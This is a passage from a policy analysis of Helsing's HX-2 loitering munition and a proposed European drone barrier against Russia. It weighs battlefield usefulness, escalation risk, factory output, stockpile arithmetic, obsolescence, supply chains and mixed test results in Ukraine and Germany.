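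Drones are also slow to respond. Ukrainian commanders still prize anti-tank missiles and artillery when Russia tries to break through, Bronk writes, because these are quicker and more reliable against vehicles. An HX-2 at its top speed of 250 km/h needs 24 minutes to cover 100 km, while a shell takes a minute or two to reach a target within its range. Small Wars Journal (2025) adds that artillery works in all weather and drones can't match its volume of fire. EurAsian Times' *Drone Wall To Defend Europe?* reports that when the German parliament looked at the drone wall, a defence ministry spokesman said credible deterrence still needed tanks, combat aircraft, artillery and ships as well as drones.

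Bronk would rely on air power instead. Once NATO aircraft can fly over the battlefield, they can drop 500-pound guided bombs that cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, less than half the price of an HX-2, which carries a 4.5 kg warhead. NATO would first have to break Russia's ground-based air defences, which Bronk would saturate with cheap drones and decoys. He cites Israel's air campaign against Iran, which had hundreds of thousands of drones, as a recent demonstration of what air power can do.

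Iran's air defences were much weaker than Russia's, though, and it is not clear how quickly European air forces could break through Russia's without the United States. Rosenberg says NATO still depends heavily on America for intelligence, long-range weapons and command. Bronk thinks European air forces could realistically develop the ability to break through, but only with urgent investment. Strike drones would be most valuable in the meantime, and in the first days of a war, before aircraft could operate freely.

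Much of the disagreement is about what Europe would give up to buy the drones. Bronk's objection on this point is weaker than it looks, because Europe could afford them without cancelling its artillery or jets. *Defending Europe, Deterring Russia* (Everts and Scazzieri, 2026) puts European military spending in 2025 at €436 billion, at 2021 prices. At the German price, even Reil's 100,000 drones would take up about 1.5 percent of that, before the costs of crews and replacements. Buying them would be a mistake only if governments used them as a reason to stop buying artillery and jets.

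### What drones have stopped in Ukraine

Bronk himself supplies some of the best evidence for the other side. He calls drones the main cause of Russian losses of soldiers and vehicles in Ukraine. They were a large part of why Ukraine prevented any large-scale Russian breakthrough in 2024 and the first half of 2025, despite being short of soldiers and ammunition.

Ukraine has needed a huge number of drones to defend itself. According to President Zelenskyy, it made more than 2 million first-person-view drones in 2024, and its target for all drones in 2025 was 4.5 million. At the 2024 rate, its factories made 100,000 every 18 days. The HX-2 is a bigger weapon, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Bronk doubts that tens or even hundreds of thousands of drones like it would transform NATO's position.

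The Russians kept advancing, though slowly. In his chapter of Everts and Scazzieri, Ondrej Ditrych cites estimates that Russia lost 415,000 soldiers in 2025, including the wounded, and recruited almost exactly as many. It accepted even higher infantry casualties to save vehicles.

Slowing a Russian advance might be enough for NATO. If drones could hold an invasion to the pace of the fighting in the Donbas, Russia couldn't seize territory before reinforcements arrived, and Rosenberg's main scenario would fail. But Ukraine slowed Russia to that pace from behind minefields and trenches, with crews who had years of practice. In the first two years of the war, it beat Russian forces mainly with artillery, anti-tank missiles and infantry. The war therefore provides no example of drones being used in anything like today's numbers in the first days of an invasion, which is the case Reil and Scherf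 care about.

Russia might also choose to fight a long war. Rosenberg thinks Moscow would prefer a quick land grab and fall back on attrition. Ditrych thinks the fighting in Ukraine has made Russian strategists more doubtful about lightning war, and that they would expect a war with Europe to require mobilising their whole society. A stockpile of drones is better suited to a quick war. In a long one, most of the drones would be gone early, and the outcome would depend on how fast Europe could make more.

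Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. Rosenberg said that Ukrainian soldiers had recently joined training rotations in Germany, sometimes fighting against American troops and sometimes embedded with them, so that planners could see how much capability the Ukrainians added. He didn't say how many took part or who won. The exercises show that the US Army wants to learn from Ukraine's drone crews, but his description of them gives little evidence about whether a drone barrier would hold.

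### Whether the drones would provoke Russia

A belt of strike drones would look threatening to Russia. HX-2s have a range of 100 km, so those based in Poland and Lithuania could reach most of Kaliningrad, and Russian commanders couldn't be sure that NATO would use them only after an invasion. Ditrych writes that Moscow has almost always presented its own moves as a defence against Western pressure, so it would almost certainly describe the drones as such pressure.

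He also writes that Russia acts mainly on its own ambitions. If so, leaving out the drones wouldn't make Moscow less hostile, and it would complain about something else. An HX-2 can't occupy territory or reach Moscow. A plan to attack Russia's air defences and missile sites, which Bronk and the American army want, gives Russian leaders more to fear than the HX-2 does. So does Sauer's suggestion in Meduza that Europe should be able to destroy the sites from which Russia launches its drones.

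The danger would be greater in a crisis because the drones are most useful close to the border and in the first hours. This gives Russia a reason to destroy them early and NATO a reason to fire before it loses them. Each side might then read the other's precautions as the start of an attack. NATO could reduce this risk by dispersing the drones, protecting them with interceptors and keeping them farther back, but moving them back would shorten their reach across the border by the same distance.

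Sauer thinks a strong defence can also make a country calmer. After Russian fighter jets violated Estonian airspace in September 2025, he heard the commander of Finland's armed forces say that NATO should under no circumstances shoot such jets down. Finland takes a very tough line on Russia, but in Sauer's view it could show restraint because it knew it could defend itself.

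## Whether Helsing's factories can supply enough drones that work

An army fighting off an invasion could use up its drones within weeks. To replace them, Helsing intends to build drone plants, which it calls Resilience Factories, in several countries. According to Helsing's *Resilience Factories*, each plant can hire local workers and buy from local suppliers, which would give governments control over their own production.

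Helsing kept the hardware simple partly so that its factories could build enough drones. Resilience Media reported from a press day in July 2025 that the drone's core frame takes about 45 minutes to assemble, without motors or electronics. If one worker can do that alone, fewer than 200 people on eight-hour shifts could assemble 2,000 frames a day. Motors, electronics, warheads and testing are more likely than frame assembly to hold up production.

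Several plants are also harder to knock out than one. The Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'* relays a *New York Times* report on a plant in southern Germany with about 100 workers, many from car factories that were cutting jobs. Helsing's name appears nowhere on the site, and staff can take the machinery apart and move it within a day.

A plant in every country could be wasteful, though. Köhler complained at the press day that Europe spreads its AI funding too thinly because each country wants its own champions, and national drone plants could have the same problem. Helsing plans to address this by building the same design at every plant. *Helsing's second German Resilience factory is live* (Biggs, 2026) attributes this plan to Michael Schwekutsch, who runs Helsing's hardware business and previously scaled up production at Tesla.

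### Capacity, output and deliveries

Helsing's production figures are easy to misread because they mostly describe what a plant could make. In February 2025, Helsing announced its first plant with an initial capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month (Helsing, 2025). Five months later, Simon Brünjes put the figure at 450, rising to 1,000 if necessary, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. Calibre Defence adds that the increase would require more staff and training, so the higher figure was apparently what the plant could produce with a full workforce.

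Brünjes expected a second plant to bring the total to 2,500 a month. In February 2026 Biggs reported that this plant was making 1,000 a month, with room for another 400 to 600. But Schwekutsch said in the same article that Helsing had "scaled up two production sites" and was set up to ship "more than a thousand units per month", which sounds like the total for both sites.

Actual deliveries were lower still. In January 2026 Helsing said it was sending Ukraine several hundred drones a month. It had little reason to make 1,000 a month, because Ukraine was then by far its largest customer for strike drones, as Germany had not yet approved its own purchase. At 500 a month, the 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine would take a year.

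Helsing has changed its plans for other countries. In December 2024 a Helsing spokesperson said the company would mass-produce the HX-2 in Britain, where factories could make "tens of thousands" of drones a year, according to Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*. But the British plant that Helsing later announced, in Plymouth, is for underwater gliders.

Helsing plans to invest $50 million in its next HX-2 factory, in Martinsburg, West Virginia. The plant would make 2,000 drones a month at full capacity, although Helsing had no contract with the US government when Lunden (2026) reported the plan in July in *Helsing opens its first US factory, in West Virginia*. Russia would find this plant much harder to attack than one in Bavaria, but Washington could keep the drones for its own forces in a crisis. Helsing argues for European plants because it thinks governments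 shouldn't depend on supplies they don't control.

### The 200,000 drones Germany would need

At the press day, Helsing's staff gave an estimate of how many drones the German army would need in a full-scale war with Russia. They said they had been briefed that it would use up to 2,000 a day and would need enough for 60 days, while factories increased production. That comes to 120,000. They also expected Russia to destroy 40 to 50 percent of the stock in its depots in the first hours. At 40 percent, the army would have to start with

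$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 60}{1-0.4}=200{,}000$$

drones, and at 50 percent with 240,000. The 200,000 is for Germany alone, yet it is twice the number that Reil had said five months earlier would deter an invasion of all Europe.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because Reil was talking about preventing a war and his colleagues about fighting one for two months. A smaller stock might be enough to persuade Russia that its first attack would fail. But if Russia destroyed 40 percent of 100,000 drones, the German army alone would use up the rest in 30 days. If Helsing's staff are right about the rate of use, Reil's number looks much too low for a continent.

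However, their rate may be too high for the HX-2. Resilience Media's account refers to 2,000 "autonomous systems" a day, which could include many kinds of drone, while Fiorenza reports the total as a requirement for HX-2s. The closest comparison is Russia's Lancet, the drone Helsing designed the HX-2 to outperform. Calibre Defence says the pro-Russian group LostArmour recorded 300 Lancet attacks in May 2024, the busiest month. Some attacks will have gone unrecorded, but 2,000 HX-2s a day would be 200 times the recorded rate.

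As a total for drones of all kinds, 2,000 a day is modest. Ukraine made 4.5 million drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day, according to *Drone tech evolves every 3-6 months, leaving Europe buying outpaced systems* (Kiorri, 2026). An army could use small, cheap drones for nearby targets and save its HX-2s for distant ones.

Helsing could not build the full stockpile quickly by itself. The table shows how long it would take at different rates of production.

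| HX-2s per month | Basis | Time to make 100,000 | Time to make 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Illustration of "several hundred" | 16 years 8 months | 33 years 4 months |
| 1,000 | About what Schwekutsch described | 8 years 4 months | 16 years 8 months |
| 2,500 | Brünjes's total for two plants | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 8,333 | Schwekutsch's aim of 100,000 a year | 1 year | 2 years |

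Building 200,000 drones at 2,500 a month would take 80 months. A stockpile started in early 2027 would be complete in late 2033, well after 2030, when Connolly expects Russia to be able to threaten NATO's eastern flank. Other companies can make strike drones, which would shorten the wait.

Protecting the depots might be the quickest improvement. If Russia could destroy only 20 percent of the stock, Germany would need 150,000 drones instead of 200,000. The difference of 50,000 drones is 20 months of production at 2,500 a month.

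The cost is uncertain. The Asia Business Daily gives a price of about €17,500 per HX-2, but Germany's order works out to €63,000 per drone, which may include other equipment. An order of 200,000 drones would cost €3.5 billion at the lower price and €12.6 billion at the higher one.

### Replacing drones during a war

The estimate also assumes that factories could catch up within 60 days. To replace 2,000 drones a day, they would have to make 60,000 a month, 24 times what Brünjes expected from two plants. Even Schwekutsch's 100,000 a year is only about 270 a day. In February 2025, Helsing promised that its network could increase output to tens of thousands of units in a conflict. It didn't specify whether that meant per month or per year, and the output would be close to enough only if it meant per month.

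Schwekutsch said the second German plant "did not exist six months ago". Six months is very fast for an arms factory, but three times as long as the 60 days. If Germany had to wait that long for new plants, it would need about 360,000 drones, not counting any losses in depots. Keeping finished but half-idle plants in peacetime would be quicker, and governments would probably have to pay for them.

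Warheads could take longer to supply than the drones. Helsing and the French explosives maker Eurenco agreed in 2026 to develop a European warhead for the HX-2. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing and Eurenco sign agreement to develop sovereign European warheads* reports that the companies say waits of 12 to 24 months for propellants and explosives are now normal. To expand production in two months, Europe would therefore have to stockpile explosives or finished warheads. Calibre Defence puts the HX-2's payload at up to 4 kg, so 2,000 warheads would weigh up to eight tonnes. Stockpiling would be fairly cheap, since changes to Russian jammers wouldn't make the explosives obsolete.

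### Drones that go out of date in storage

The drones themselves go out of date. Nikolaus Lang of the consultancy BCG told Kiorri that drones evolve every three to six months, and that buying millions that "will be obsolete in 12 months" is hard to justify. At 2,500 a month, the first drones in a stockpile of 200,000 would be more than six years old when the last arrived.

The useful life of a drone limits how large the stockpile can get. If an HX-2 stays useful for three years, a producer making 2,500 a month can stockpile at most 90,000 useful ones, because after three years each new drone only replaces one that is no longer useful. If it stays useful for one year, the limit is 30,000, and holding 200,000 would require almost 17,000 new drones a month.

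Helsing's best reply is that the HX-2's effectiveness comes mostly from its software. Army Recognition's *Germany approves 540M medium-range loitering munition procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* explains that an army could update the autonomy and the protection against jamming across its whole fleet without waiting for a hardware upgrade. If so, a six-year-old airframe could run current software.

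Updating the drones' software works only if the old hardware can run the new version. Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, were a novelty in 2024. A year later, Kiorri writes, Russia was making at least 6,000 a month of a single model. A software update can't add a cable, a better radio or a thermal camera. Helsing could make such parts easy to replace, but someone would still have to install them in 200,000 drones.

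Germany has tried to limit the risk through its contracts. They contain termination criteria and "innovation clauses" to keep up with the pace of development, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). European armies could also send their older drones to Ukraine or use them in training while they are still useful. A smaller stock that a factory keeps renewing is probably better than a huge one that an army buys once, although the factory alone wouldn't help in the first weeks of a war.

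### Small orders and Chinese parts

Factories need steady orders to stay busy. In July, RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) republished a *Financial Times* comment saying that even the big drone companies have "relatively small contracts" and that this hampers their attempts to expand. Poland has agreed to buy 10,000 Warmate drones from the Polish company WB Electronics, but the agreement runs until 2035. Kiorri reports that national governments still make about 80 percent of European defence purchases separately, which makes it harder to produce any one design in large numbers.

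Governments have good reason to start with small orders, because they don't want to be left with thousands of drones that are outdated or never worked. But Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, said in RUSI's *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026) that sending Ukraine a few hundred drones at a time won't produce great results if nobody can modify them quickly. Helsing has partly avoided this dilemma by building plants with investors' money before the orders arrive, but investors are unlikely to pay for idle plants indefinitely.

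A shortage of Chinese parts could also stop production. Kiorri writes that many European drones contain them and that this worries NATO allies, but doesn't mention the HX-2. In a war between Russia and NATO, China could cut off supplies without joining the fighting, and European plants with no substitute parts would then have to stop.

Helsing says it wants to avoid this kind of dependence. When it announced the Eurenco agreement, its chief commercial officer, Frank Dirksen, said that armed forces "cannot depend on platforms whose supply chains they do not control". That agreement and a partnership with Instalaza both cover warheads, but neither deal determines where the motors, batteries and chips come from. Helsing says it can trace every component, so governments could ask for that information before they place a large order.

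### The HX-2 in Ukraine

All of these calculations assume that the drones work. On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had put off further orders from Helsing after problems in frontline tests. Its evidence included a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025, according to *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026). According to the Kyiv Post, the presentation stated that only 25 percent of the HX-2s had launched successfully. It also stated that both of Helsing's drones lacked the promised AI for navigating, finding targets and steering the final dive.

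About 40 percent of the HF-1s that Helsing had delivered were still in Ukraine's stores. Germany did not plan to order more until Ukraine expressed interest. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation.

The missing AI was a more serious problem than the failed launches, because saturation, as Reil described it, would not work without the AI. Militarnyi reported that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult. Helsing can repair a catapult without changing the drone.

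The German newspaper *Die Welt* then cited a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 attempts. According to Militarnyi's summary, the misses had mostly technical causes and little to do with Russian air defences. The causes included unstable video, a limited ability to find targets, and touchscreen controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres. If only a quarter of drones launched and about 36 percent of those hit, each drone had about a 9 percent chance of success, and an army would need about 25 per target for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit.

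Helsing (2026) rejected Bloomberg's report the same day. It said more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order the HX-2 and the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. Ukraine had approved the drone for use at the front and listed it in a central ordering system. This doesn't fully contradict Bloomberg, because units can want a drone that their government has not agreed to buy. In a statement reported by the Kyiv Post, Helsing also said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected Bloomberg's finding that many of the drones failed to launch.

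Reporters from DW later watched a Ukrainian crew use the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. On the first attempt, the motor failed to start because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on the second, but cloud made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the mission. On its next deployment, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The commander, call sign Black, said the HX-2 could find targets independently and fly on by itself once the pilot had confirmed one, so at least some of the missing AI was working by then.

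Black also said the HX-2 was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones. Helsing had promised "total resistance" to it in the French version of its February 2025 announcement. Black's account is more believable, because Helsing told DW it was still adapting the drone to Russian jamming.

Helsing's statements about the HX-2 in July 2026 were hard to reconcile. DW quoted the company as saying that the drone had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment. Two weeks later, a Helsing press release published by sUAS News, *Helsing Expands U.S. Market, Selecting West Virginia For Its First U.S. Resilience* (2026), called it "combat-proven" and said thousands had been deployed to the front. Both statements about numbers could be true if Ukraine had received thousands but flown few of them, though "combat-proven" would then be an exaggeration.

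Scherf told the *New York Times* that month that about 70 percent of Helsing's drones in Ukraine had completed their missions. He appears to have included the HF-1, and the figure depends on what counts as completing a mission. Still, the HF-1's record gives some reason to expect improvement. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the sergeant who had criticised its price, told DW that the drone performed badly at first, but that Helsing responded to complaints and it had since hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk.

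### Germany's order and the live-warhead trials

The HX-2 has done far better in tests away from the war. General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, put the hit probability of both the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival drone from the German company Stark, above 90 percent, Kohanets and Frolova reported. In Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

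The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 15 of 17 and 5 of 14 less than 1% of the time. DW's report suggests that the gap arose partly because Helsing fixed serious faults between the tests and partly because the front is much harder than an exercise.

In February 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved the purchase of 4,300 HX-2s, the first step in a programme worth up to €4.4 billion through 2029, Großwald reported. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required the government to return for approval before spending more. At the price of the first batch, €1 billion would buy about 16,000 HX-2s, or 8 percent of the 200,000 that Helsing's staff said Germany needed.

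Even the 4,300 are not yet a firm order. Parliament allows the army to buy drones in series only after they pass qualification, the full tests of their safety, function and effect. The firm orders so far cover only drones for those tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

The HX-2 passed an important part of qualification in mid-November 2026, as the Virtus had at the end of August. Testers flew the HX-2 with live warheads against hard targets at the army's range in Meppen to see whether it would hit reliably and whether the warhead would go off properly. This is progress for a drone that often failed to leave its catapult a year earlier, but the trials didn't include Russian jammers that change from month to month.

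CPM Defence Network reports that the rest of the qualification is still under way. Germany expects its first deliveries before the end of 2026, so that soldiers can start training. Panzerbrigade 45, the German brigade in Lithuania, will be the first large unit to receive the drones, starting in 2027.
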